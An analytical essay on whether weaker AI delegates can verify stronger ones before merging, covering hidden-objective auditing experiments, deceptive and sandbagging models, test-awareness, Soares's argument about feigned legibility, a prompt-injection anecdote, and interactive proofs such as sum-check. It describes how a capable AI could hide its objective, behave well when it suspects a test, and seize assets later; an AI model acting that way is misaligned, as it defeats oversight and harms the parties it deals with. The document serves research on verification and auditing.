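# Verification between AI agents of unequal capability, and what it means for merging them

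## What it means for two AI delegates to merge, and what each must check

An AI delegate is an agent that acts and bargains for one person or group, called its principal. Two delegates whose principals want different things can trade, sign contracts or keep apart. They can also merge, which means that both hand their resources to a single agent that pursues an agreed combination of their objectives. An agent's objective is whatever its choices actually promote, which may differ from what it says it wants. So before merging, each delegate has to find out the other's actual objective and what the merged agent will do. This is hard even between equals, and a much more capable delegate may be able to hide things that the weaker one cannot find.

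### Delegates, and why some are better than others

Delegates of this kind already exist in part as products, but they are still partly a proposal. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) describes a personal agent that stays with its user across tasks and acts on the user's aims, values and limits without asking for approval of every step. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines an advocate for every individual that would settle small conflicts with other people's advocates, such as disputes over street noise or a delivery truck's route.

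Modest versions of AI delegates already work. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's AI model, Claude, briefly interviewed 69 employees. Claude agents then bought and sold the employees' belongings without consulting them again. In the one run that counted, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. These delegates only traded, and nobody has yet had to decide whether to let two of them merge.

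A delegate also works from an imperfect picture of its principal. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents exchanged books, compared each agent's ranking of ten books with its person's ranking. After a five-minute chat, the two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. A merger combines the delegates' objectives, so a person's wishes enter only as her delegate understands them, including any errors. Those errors are a problem between her and her own agent, whether or not anyone merges.

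*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the differences in capability between delegates into availability (whether someone can get and use an agent at all), quality and quantity. Quality covers the underlying model's knowledge and reasoning, but also speed, reliability, disposition and access to tools. Much of the inequality comes from money, because only a few firms can afford to train the best models, abler models usually cost more for each unit of text they process, and hard tasks use more text. Companies that control databases and software platforms also decide which agents can act there. Releasing a model's weights for anyone to run removes one barrier, but users still need hardware and engineering skill. Two delegates that run on the same model can therefore differ in capability if one has a hundred times the computing budget.

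Krier expects such gaps to shrink. He argues that costs fall and that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's; in the meantime, governments or charities could pay for baseline agents, much as states pay for public defenders. The phone comparison seems weak because my neighbour's better phone doesn't affect my calls, but my agent does worse in a negotiation when the other side's agent is better. Sharp and colleagues identify direct competition between agents as one of two things that set this inequality apart from earlier technological divides. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that the worse-equipped agent predictably loses, and mentions credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar capability. But somebody would have to verify the credentials, and an agent that gains by looking weak could deliberately underperform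 on the test.

### Merging instead of trading

Discussions of mergers usually start from Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a short post to the SL4 mailing list. Dai begins with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds agency costs, the losses when managers and employees pursue their own ends instead of the owners'.

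Dai suggests that two AIs face the same choice, but can merge without lasting agency costs. They can create a third AI that tries to optimise a weighted average of their two utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI has no private goals that would create such costs. Each original AI only has to verify, while the new one is being built, that it will optimise the agreed function. This single check replaces enforcement that would otherwise last as long as the two had dealings. Dai says this check seems much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running, and much of the argument depends on that claim.

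The agent that two merging delegates build together is their successor. In Dai's version it maximises

w1·U1 + w2·U2

U1 and U2 are the delegates' utility functions. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and the agent picks the action whose outcomes have the highest average number, given their probabilities. The weights w1 and w2 are positive numbers that add up to 1 and set how much each delegate's preferences count.

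Suppose two delegates pool their principals' money to develop a plot of land. The first principal wants a workshop, the second a garden, and a mixed plan is possible:

| Plan | U1 | U2 | Successor's score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Mixed plan | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Garden | 0 | 10 | 5 |

At equal weights the successor builds the mixed plan, and once w1 rises above two thirds it builds the workshop. If every value in U1 is multiplied by ten, the first delegate's preferences don't change, so acting alone it would behave as before. But the successor would now build the workshop even at equal weights, because the workshop scores 50 and the mixed plan 38. A delegate can therefore gain weight without bargaining for it by getting its numbers accepted on an inflated scale.

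The standard reason for using a weighted sum is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states it in terms of one agent that serves two principals. The agent's policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would do better for one principal without doing worse for the other. If the principals assign the same probabilities to outcomes, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

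The condition about probabilities matters a lot. Critch and Russell imagine Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An even split gives each of them 20. But if the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer that policy. No agent that gives their interests fixed weights can carry it out. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent has to shift priority over time towards the principal whose beliefs better predicted what the agent then observed. Their proof assumes that the principals have already finished checking each other, so that each knows what the other believes and which policy the agent will follow.

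Dai also found a problem with the formula within two months of proposing it. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes one AI that gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and nothing otherwise, and another that has the same goal for staples. They cannot both succeed, but they can both fail, for instance by fighting a ruinous war. A successor that maximises the sum of their utilities would put everything into whichever goal is slightly more likely to succeed. The other AI can foresee this and would refuse to merge. It would accept something close to a 50% chance of getting its way, so the two might agree to let a coin decide. But under standard decision theory, an agent cannot prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to both of those outcomes.

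The weighted sum is therefore the simplest case of a merger. "An agreed combination of objectives" must also cover a lottery, or weights that change as evidence comes in. With each addition, a delegate has more to verify about the successor.

### What each side has to check

A delegate considering a merger needs to know four things: the counterpart's present objective, each side's disagreement point (what it gets if no deal is made), the successor's objective, and whether the resources have actually been transferred. These require quite different kinds of evidence.

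A delegate needs to know its counterpart's objective to judge whether a merger offers any gain and to fill in the other half of the formula. It cannot observe that objective directly, though the counterpart's statements, past behaviour and code may all be evidence of it. Lying about an objective doesn't always help the liar, because the successor will pursue whatever the liar claimed to want, but sometimes it does. In the plot of land example, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and both scales running from 0 to 10, the mixed plan wins if both delegates report truthfully. If the first delegate reports that the mixed plan is worth only 3 to it, when the true figure is 7, the successor builds the workshop and the first delegate gets 10 instead of 7.

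A competent auditor can check some parts of the disagreement point, such as bank balances, hardware and contracts with third parties, without knowing what the counterpart wants. But whether the counterpart would leave the weaker side alone, undercut it or attack it after talks fail depends on its aims and plans, and how much it would mind the failure depends on its utility function.

To check the successor's objective, the delegates again need to know something about a mind, but this mind is new, and both of them can be present while it is built. An existing AI has a history that only it knows, and it may show a visitor code that it does not run. Dai's parenthetical remark might therefore be right, though joint construction has its own difficulties when only one of the builders fully understands the design. In Dai's post, each AI does its own verifying, and the post does not discuss the case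 in which one of them is much better at it.

A delegate can verify the transfer of resources without knowing anything about the counterpart's mind, by checking that the successor controls the accounts, machines and passwords. But this confirms only that the declared resources have arrived, and the counterpart may not have declared everything. Information is the worst case because the counterpart can hand over a copy and keep the original. It could surrender every listed asset and still keep a hidden copy of itself, with some money to run on. To rule that out, the weaker side has to search the world for hidden assets, which may be very hard but does not require reading the counterpart's thoughts.

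A mistake about the successor is far worse than a mistake about the counterpart's objective, because the successor holds everything that both sides had. If the successor is sound, the transfer is complete and the original agents have shut down, a counterpart that lied about its objective can no longer act on its real one, and the only lasting effect of the lie is that its side got an unfair share. A weak delegate therefore has some reason to put most of its effort into checking the successor and to accept some ignorance about the counterpart.

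### What a capability gap changes

People who worry about a stronger counterpart often run together three advantages that it might have.

The stronger delegate can have three advantages in a merger. First, if it has more computing power or money, it would do better alone if talks failed, so it can ask for more. This requires no deceit, and both sides may agree on the facts. Second, it may be better at bargaining: finding better packages, timing its offers and holding out for the right concessions. Third, it may know when the weaker delegate is deceiving it, and may be able to deceive the weaker delegate without getting caught.

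Project Deal shows that a model can negotiate better prices without having more power outside the negotiation. In two of its runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant either its strongest model of the time or its smallest. Participants had the same $100 budget and the same belongings whichever model they drew, so neither model had more to fall back on if a negotiation broke down. The stronger model still got better prices. The experiment does not show how much of this advantage came from haggling and how much from reading the other side.

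Unequal bargaining skill and deception also need different remedies. Two delegates could take most of the skill out of bargaining by adopting a fixed rule for dividing the gains. But the rule would not protect a weaker side that had been lied to about the numbers that go into it, and it would not change the stronger side's outside options. To guard against deception, the weaker side needs a way to check claims that it could not have worked out for itself, which is the problem of verification.

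It is unclear how large the knowledge gaps between present-day agents are. Sharp and colleagues list as an open research question how far gaps in quality allow abler agents to persuade or manipulate weaker ones. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, describes one anecdote, a negotiation in which an agent tried to extract private information from another by prompt injection, that is, by planting text that the other agent would mistake for an instruction. According to the same report, Anthropic has been weighing how suspicious its agents should be of AI counterparts, and wants them wary without being paranoid.

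### Agents with no utility function to read

The main doubt about this picture is that today's AI agents may have no utility functions for the formula to combine. They are neural networks that acquire their behaviour through training. Nobody writes down a utility function for them, and there may be no particular part of the network that contains one. If so, the claim that two AIs could merge by adding up their utility functions is hardly more plausible than the same claim about two people.

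Dai saw part of this difficulty in 2008. Dai had already argued that intelligence is more than optimisation, and suggested that an AI might first satisfy any goals that cannot be treated as optimisation problems (such as answering philosophical questions) and then optimise for the rest. In later discussions Dai gave two further replies. The first is that AIs which improve themselves will probably develop a stable, explicit representation of their values, because it protects them against drift and manipulation and makes coordination easier. This prediction about future systems does not help two delegates that lack such a representation now.

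Dai also replies that a merger does not need utility functions. Two agents could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between their own. The closest human analogy is perhaps a couple raising a child, though Dai expects the process to be much more efficient and reliable for AIs than for people.

This second reply seems right, though limited, and it is enough to keep mergers an option. But it makes the single check at construction harder. A delegate with a formula knows exactly what the successor should maximise and can look for departures from it. If the two sides negotiate a compromise instead, they may have only a verbal description and a set of examples, and each may privately expect something different in cases the examples don't cover. The abler delegate will probably foresee more of those cases, and it can keep quiet about the ones that favour it.

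## Why inspecting a stronger agent may not reveal its objective

Suppose the stronger delegate hands over all its source code and the weights of its neural network, the billions of numbers set by training. Suppose also that these are the real ones, since proving that the code shown is the code that runs is a separate problem. The weaker delegate can now read the files, run copies of the stronger one and watch what they do. It may still fail to learn the stronger delegate's objective, though some of the usual arguments for this are much better than others.

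### What Rice's theorem rules out

People often begin with Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. By this theorem, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. A property is behavioural if it depends on what the program does when it runs, such as whether it will ever send money to a certain account. Whether the program contains a certain instruction is not a behavioural property, because it depends only on the program's text.

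No checker can tell, for every delegate, whether it will ever seize its partner's assets. To see why, take any program A and write a delegate that runs A for n steps on day n, seizes the assets if A has finished by then, and otherwise leaves them alone. This delegate seizes the assets at some point if and only if A eventually finishes. A checker that could always predict a seizure could therefore determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

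The theorem excludes only a procedure that works for every program, so a particular agent may still be easy to verify. Programmers prove things about a particular program by writing it in a restricted language, or by attaching a proof that a machine can check line by line. A checker may also answer "don't know", and a cautious delegate could refuse every counterpart that gets this answer. The theorem doesn't apply to a network of fixed size that reads texts of limited length, because in principle someone could try every text. But if the network has a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10^5000 texts of a thousand pieces, which is far too many to try in practice.

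A weaker delegate can feasibly verify a stronger one that was designed to be checked, but today's large neural networks are not designed that way. A stronger delegate that is trying to deceive can also choose a design that is hard to check. Cryptographic results limit what an inspector can rule out about a trained network, even with access to all its weights.

### Two objectives that lead to the same choices

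A delegate's objective is harder to determine than its behaviour, because different objectives can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a stronger delegate has traded with a weaker one for years, and its objective may be either fair or grasping. With a fair objective, it counts a dollar taken from its partner as a dollar lost. With a grasping one, it counts every dollar it ends up with as a gain, however it got it. The stronger delegate sometimes holds its partner's property. If it keeps that property, the partner will stop trading with it, and it will lose $40,000 in future profits.

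| What the agent holds | Value if it keeps everything | Future profit lost | Choice if fair | Choice if grasping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deposit | $5,000 | $40,000 | Return it | Return it |
| Goods to sell for the partner | $20,000 | $40,000 | Return them | Return them |
| The partner's share after a merger | $100,000 | $0 | Honour the agreement | Keep it |

In the last row, the partner has nothing left to trade with, so no future profit is at stake. Until then, the two objectives produce identical records over any number of years. The grasping agent did not have to pretend, because returning the property was its best option each time.

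The ambiguity is greater if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model an agent as a reward function, which scores what it does in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner always leads from one to the other. For example, a delegate that always sells at high prices may want to make money and be good at bargaining, or it may want to lose money and always be wrong about how to do it.

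Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot identify an agent's reward function by choosing the simplest explanation of its behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward function and the planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. If every score in the reward function is reversed, and the planner is changed to work against the scores it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the description is hardly longer. Some absurd explanations are even shorter than the sensible one, such as an agent with no preferences whose planner always produces exactly this behaviour. (Simplicity depends partly on the programming language, so they claim this only for "reasonable" languages.) More observation cannot help either, because they already assume that the observer can predict the behaviour perfectly. The observer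 needs some assumption about the planner or the reward function that does not come from observation.

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring what humans want, and humans are irrational in ways that are hard to model. A very capable AI delegate is presumably good at getting what it wants, which rules out the seller who is trying to lose money and so makes the weaker side's job easier. But this doesn't help the weaker side tell the fair agent in the table from the grasping one, because both are perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that an observer could resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in environments that cover every way the world might work. However, in one of those environments the agent already holds the merged assets, and the weaker delegate can observe that case only after losing them.

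Studying an agent's behaviour also cannot reveal an inflated utility scale, like the one that won the first delegate its workshop in the plot of land example. Armstrong and Mindermann correctly treat this ambiguity of scale as harmless for inferring preferences. But delegates that merge would have to agree on a scale, because neither could discover the right one by studying the other.

All these results are about behaviour, but the weaker delegate can also inspect the stronger agent's internals. If the code contained a utility function and a search procedure that maximised it, the delegate could read the code and immediately tell a fair agent from a greedy one. With a neural network, the delegate has to rely on interpretability tools, which translate the network's internal states into terms a person or another AI can understand. How well those tools work is an empirical question.

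### Why a test cannot stand in for the merger

If the weaker delegate has a copy of the other agent, it can run a test that it could never run on a person. It can place the copy in a simulated merger, tell the copy that it now controls everything, and watch what it does. In effect, this fills in the last row of the table before anyone hands over any money.

The copy may work out that it is in a test. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this point in 2022 about humans who hope to keep a very advanced AI unsure whether it is in a simulation. The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it, and it reacts in ways that are hard to fake. For example, a stock market's response to a clever trade comes from thousands of people. An agent can also look for the answers to problems that are very hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring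 certain large numbers. If someone can supply the answers, a lot of computing power must be available. A weaker delegate with little computing power would struggle to pass these checks.

Current models already reason about whether they are being tested, at least sometimes. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic, then ran an automated auditor on them. In one simulated scenario, an employee pressed a saboteur to release another AI model without permission. In its written reasoning, the saboteur considered whether the request was a test. It reasoned that, if so, refusing would make it look compliant and might earn it more autonomy for real sabotage later. It checked for the authorisation the employee had claimed, found none, and refused. Anyone who saw only the refusal would have marked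 it as good behaviour. The researchers could also read the reasoning, and they had not trained the model to hide its intentions.

An agent that isn't sure whether it is being tested can wait to find out. It can behave well during the simulation and the first year of the real merger, then seize the assets once it has enough evidence that the merger is real. The test has to end at some point, but the opportunity may last as long as the merged agent exists. Uncertainty could still protect the weaker side for a while, since an agent that never becomes sure may never act, but the resulting good behavior would tell the weaker side little about the agent's objective.

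The weaker delegate also has no record of how the agent acts after a merger, because no merger has happened yet. Treutlein and colleagues found that their saboteurs behaved much like harmless models on most tasks unrelated to Anthropic. They concluded that such models would be difficult to spot without data from the relevant setting.

### Soares's argument about legible agents

Soares's remarks on simulations are part of a longer argument about why humans could not safely make a deal with a misaligned superintelligence, even if both would gain. He imagines people who have locked up an AI that wants only paperclips and are considering releasing it in exchange for its promise to use half of the reachable universe for paperclips and leave them the other half.

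Once the AI is free, keeping the promise means giving up half a universe. Soares supposes that the AI reasons carefully about how people's decisions depend on what it will do. It then keeps its promise if the people would have foreseen a betrayal and left it locked up, but if they would have released it anyway, it gets more paperclips by cheating them.

So the people's decision has to depend on what this particular AI will really do, and a reasonable guess isn't enough. Say they study the code, put the chance that the AI keeps its promise at 50%, and decide that a quarter of the universe on average is better than what they expect from the next AI. They would also have released a traitor whose code looked the same to them, and the traitor would end up with twice as many paperclips as an honest AI. This AI's decision depends on whether these people could tell from its code that it would betray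 them, so it doesn't help if they are better than chance at sorting honest AIs from dishonest ones in general.

An AI that would keep the deal therefore has a strong reason to be legible, meaning that the humans can correctly tell what it will do. But it has a stronger reason to look legible when it isn't, because then it gets out and also keeps everything. Soares argues that this deception need not deter other powerful agents from dealing with the AI, because it can hide a small component in a part of its design that the humans can't follow. A more capable reader would find the component and understand that the AI cheats only those who can't find it. The AI could then go on trading with its peers, who would be able to read it even though the humans couldn't.

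He adds that people who could read an AI well enough to make such a deal safely could probably build an AI that shares their values, and would then not need the deal.

Soares was writing about humans and a misaligned AI, and not all of his argument applies to two AIs that bargain for different people. But the decision must still depend on what the other side actually does, even if the weaker party is a machine. The argument would not apply to a delegate that values keeping its word for its own sake, but the weaker side would have to verify that the delegate has this value, which is no easier than the original problem.

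The stronger agent is also tempted to look legible here, though how strongly depends on how much the weaker side owns. Suppose two delegates have assets worth 100 in total, a merger would raise that to 110, and they agree to divide the new total in proportion to what each put in. If the weaker delegate catches an attempt at deception, there is no merger and each keeps what it had.

| Weaker side's contribution | Stronger side's result if honest | If it deceives successfully | If caught | Chance of being caught that deters deception |
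|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 77 | 110 | 70 | above 82.5% |
| 1 | 108.9 | 110 | 99 | above 10% |

If the weaker side brings 30 to the merger, its inspection has to be very good to make honesty the stronger side's better policy. A check that catches one deception in eight is enough if it brings only 1, because the stronger side would be risking its own gain from the merger for very little. The humans in Soares's argument offer half a universe, which is about the worst case for them. A weaker side that inspects poorly but has few assets may be safer than his argument suggests, provided the stronger side loses the deal when it is caught.

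His point about peers is less certain for delegates. The peers in his essay are hypothetical aliens, and he doubts that trade with all of them would be worth as much as half a universe. Delegates have real peers, perhaps thousands of them, and one merger may be worth little compared with all that future business. If other strong delegates refused to deal with an agent built to exploit the weak, the agent could lose more than it gained by hiding such a component. But a delegate that can find the component is in no danger from it, and I doubt that it would refuse on principle alone.

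In most mergers, a weaker delegate that could read its counterpart's objective would still need the deal, because it wants access to what the counterpart owns and can't get that by building a trustworthy AI of its own.

Soares also assumes a capability gap so large that he expects the AI to manipulate or hack the humans long before they finish inspecting it. Two delegates may be much closer in capability. They may even run on the same underlying model, with one able to pay for far more computing time. The weaker delegate then already has a copy of most of what it needs to understand, and can concentrate on the differences.

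### Experiments with planted objectives

Researchers use auditing games to measure how much inspection reveals. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other people or AI systems try to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model catered to 52 invented biases and had learned to conceal this. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, with varying access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. *Diff Mining* (2026) puts the effort at tens of researcher-hours.

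An investigator's chance of finding a hidden objective depends heavily on what they can access. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that tools which read the network's internal states could recover hidden objectives in the Marks experiment, while asking the model directly worked 0% of the time under realistic conditions. Anthropic later described an open-source copy of the model that also withstood black-box attacks, which use only the model's input and output text.

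In later work on such copies, auditors altered the model as well as reading it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) added a second, honest persona with access to the model's internal states. This persona detected the concealed cheating with 96% accuracy, against 0% when the researchers asked the unaltered model to review its own work. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. Over 100 questions, the copy with the add-on disclosed 16 of its 52 trained behaviours, while the unaltered copy disclosed 2. But the model never stated the objective behind them, which was to get high scores from reward models. A delegate with these results would have a long list of the agent's odd habits but would still have to guess its objective.

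Marks and colleagues used a single model, so their result may depend on its peculiarities. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained all of them not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model many times. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any of them was right. The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. This rose to 58% with the best extra tool, which used another model to write many text openings for the audited model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for their add-on, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison.

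Auditors' success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target. Auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time, averaged across tools, against models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. The average fell to 22.2% against models that had learned from example conversations and received the tougher training, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation with these models by more than about two percentage points. Tools that read internal states helped auditors on the easiest models but slightly reduced their success on models given the tougher training.

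One reason the audits failed is that the auditors did not think of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A tool for reading internal states found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the auditors mostly went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easy to check whether evidence fits a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one. A weaker delegate will probably be worse at guessing what objective a stronger one might have, even if it could recognise the answer when someone suggested it.

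These experiments don't measure that effect. The auditor in AuditBench was Claude Haiku 4.5, and its main targets were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an older and probably less capable model. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) varies auditor and target size separately, but it scores how safely models behave and does not look for hidden objectives. Stronger auditors probed harder and gave safe models lower scores. This is consistent with weak auditors missing things, but it doesn't test a weak auditor against a strong agent with a hidden objective.

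Auditors can miss the objective of even a weak model. Lamerton and Roger trained three small models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. They gave auditors different amounts of advance knowledge, but no access to the models' internals. When the auditors did not know which politician the model favoured, a fixed set of questioning techniques detected nothing, even if they knew what triggered the behaviour. When they knew the name, the highest success rate for any technique on any model was 17%. A delegate considering a merger usually knows whom its counterpart represents, so it would start with the more useful knowledge, but it would not know about a loyalty to an undeclared third party. Reading samples of the training data worked better than questioning the models, which suggests that a weaker delegate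 should ask for the counterpart's training records as well as its weights.

Results are better when the target does not try to hide. In the study by Treutlein and colleagues, a human auditor with two hours and about 2,100 transcripts from an automated auditor correctly distinguished three saboteurs from two harmless models. The automated auditor's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three. It had found clear evidence against the other two, but left it out when summarising thousands of conversations.

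Hidden ability may be harder to find than hidden sabotage. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looked for models that deliberately underperformed but could not reliably tell them from harmless ones. Questioning the models failed because they convincingly imitated a weaker model. So a delegate may not be able to tell how much more capable the other agent is, which it would want to know before deciding how far to trust its own inspection.

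### Planted objectives and chosen ones

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers added the hidden behaviour to a finished model in a short, concentrated round of extra training. That tends to leave traces, which an auditor can find by comparing the model with its earlier version. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the training method matters. The researchers used seven methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily interpretability tools could find the quirk still varied a great deal. It was often harder to find when the researchers had blended it into the model's normal training, and generally much harder when the model had learned it by imitating another model's answers. Success against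 one sort of planted behaviour is therefore poor evidence of success against another. The study does not show how well the tools would work on a large, deceptive agent, because its models had only about a billion parameters and nothing to gain by hiding.

A stronger delegate's real objective would have developed over its whole training, so there may be no earlier version without it to compare against. Shenoy and colleagues ran a small test of this, using an add-on that gets models to report their hidden behaviours. Models reported two such behaviours 22% and 26% of the time when the behaviours had been added to the model used to train the add-on, but only 8% and 10% of the time when that model already had them.

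The planted models also don't adapt to the auditor. They have learned not to confess, but they don't find out which tools the auditor has and plan around them. A stronger delegate with time and money could do both, and could even retrain itself against those tools until they detected nothing.

However, reading internal states might work better on an agent that has only just decided to hide its objective than on these models. Researchers trained many of them specifically to conceal and to resist questioning, while the agent may have had no such practice. It can choose its words, but it is much less clear that it can choose its internal states. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether tools that help auditors find planted behaviours would help as much with behaviours that arise naturally.

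A weaker delegate has to assume that its counterpart may have prepared for inspection. In that case, the 22% success rate against the hardest AuditBench models seems a better guide than the Marks experiment, in which three of four teams succeeded. Even 22% may be too optimistic, because the AuditBench auditor was probably more capable than the models it inspected.

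## How a weak verifier can check the claims of one strong prover

To audit a stronger delegate, a weaker one has to guess what might be wrong with it. It is easier to have the stronger delegate make a definite claim and check only that claim. Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. For example, anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them.

Many claims have no short certificate of this kind. For example, a counterpart may claim that a program never overspends on any of a billion billion possible orders, and no obvious document would prove it. Since 1985, computer scientists have studied what a weak verifier can check by questioning a strong prover it does not trust, an exchange called an interactive proof.

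### Random challenges and repetition

Suppose the stronger delegate claims that two shipments of coffee beans are different, and the weaker one cannot tell them apart. The weaker delegate secretly tosses a coin to choose which shipment to sample, then asks the stronger one where the sample came from. If the stronger delegate can tell the beans apart, it answers correctly every time. If the shipments are identical, it can only guess, and it will be wrong half the time.

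This test is complete, because an honest prover with a true claim always passes. Its soundness error, the chance that a false claim passes, is one half. That is far too high, but the weaker delegate can reduce it by repeating the test with a fresh coin toss each time and rejecting the claim after any wrong answer. After 20 rounds, a false claim passes with probability (1/2)^20, less than one in a million. In general, k independent rounds reduce an error of e to e^k, so a cheating prover that passes one round a third of the time passes all 20 rounds about once in 3.5 billion attempts. The rounds have to be independent, and repetition doesn't help if the stronger delegate can see or predict the coin.

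In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE. This means that by questioning an all-powerful prover, a fast verifier can check exactly those claims that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. ("Moderate" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.) One such claim is that the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A computer that tried every possible game might run for longer than the age of the universe, but it would only need to remember one line of play at a time.

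### The sum-check protocol

The main tool behind Shamir's theorem is the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check the total of an enormous number of terms by computing only one of them. Justin Thaler's textbook on proof systems has a small example. Take

g(x1, x2, x3) = 2x1³ + x1x3 + x2x3

The prover claims that the values of g add up to 12 over all eight ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1.

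In its first message, the prover leaves x1 open and adds up the values at the four settings of the other two variables, which gives a polynomial in one variable, 8X³ + 2X + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 11, and the verifier checks that they add up to 12. This doesn't show that the polynomial is the right one, so the verifier picks a random number, here 2, and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value there, which is 69. The prover then fixes x1 at 2, leaves x2 open and adds up the values at the two settings of x3, and the process repeats.

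| Round | Honest prover's message | Verifier's check | Random challenge | Value to justify next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 2 | 69 |
| 2 | 34 + X | 34 + 35 = 69 | 3 | 37 |
| 3 | 16 + 5X | 16 + 21 = 37 | 6 | 46 |

Every variable now has a value, so the verifier can do the last step alone. It computes g(2, 3, 6) = 16 + 12 + 18 = 46, which matches, and accepts.

Suppose instead that the prover claims a total of 13. If it sends the true first polynomial, the verifier catches it at once, because 1 + 11 is not 13. So it has to send a false polynomial, and then further false ones to cover for it:

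| Round | Cheating prover's message | Verifier's check | Random challenge | Value to justify next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8X³ + 3X + 1 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 2 | 71 |
| 2 | 34 + 3X | 34 + 37 = 71 | 3 | 43 |
| 3 | 16 + 11X | 16 + 27 = 43 | 6 | 82 |

All three sums come out right, and the verifier catches the lie only at the end, when it computes the final value itself and gets 46 instead of the 82 that the prover's claim requires.

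The cheat could have escaped if one of its false polynomials happened to agree with the true one at the challenge. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree in at most three places, and two different straight lines in at most one. The verifier rejects any message of higher degree than g allows. In practice both sides calculate modulo a large prime p, so each challenge is one of p equally likely numbers. The cheat's chance of escaping over the three rounds is therefore at most (3 + 1 + 1)/p. If p is about 2^61, that is roughly two in a billion billion.

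The prover must not know the verifier's challenges in advance. If it had known that the first challenge would be 2, it could have claimed a total of 15 and sent 8X³ + X + 3. This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 12, which add up to 15 as required, and its value at 2 is 69, the same as the true polynomial's. The prover could then have answered every later challenge honestly, and the verifier would have accepted the wrong total. A weaker delegate therefore has to generate its random numbers somewhere that the stronger one can neither read nor influence, which may be hard if the stronger one is good at breaking into computers.

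A verifier can add up the eight terms of a three-variable sum without a prover, but a sum over 60 variables has more than a billion billion terms. Even then, the verifier only reads 60 short polynomials and evaluates g once. The method also works for questions that don't look like sums. Writing "x and y" as x·y and "not x" as 1 − x turns a logical condition into a polynomial, whose sum over all inputs is the number of inputs that satisfy the condition. For example, if the inputs are possible orders and the condition is that a payment program overspends, a delegate could ask its counterpart to prove that this number is zero.

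The honest prover, however, must be able to add up the terms. No prover could do this for a large language model, which has far too many possible inputs. For practical use, researchers look for doubly efficient proofs, in which an honest prover does little more work than the original computation takes and the verifier does much less.

### Human judgment as an oracle

The claims that matter in a merger often depend on something that nobody can write as a formula. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract drafted by an AI, where only human judgment can settle whether each passage is right. The paper treats human judgment as an oracle, which the prover and the verifier can both query but not inspect. A database or the web can also be an oracle.

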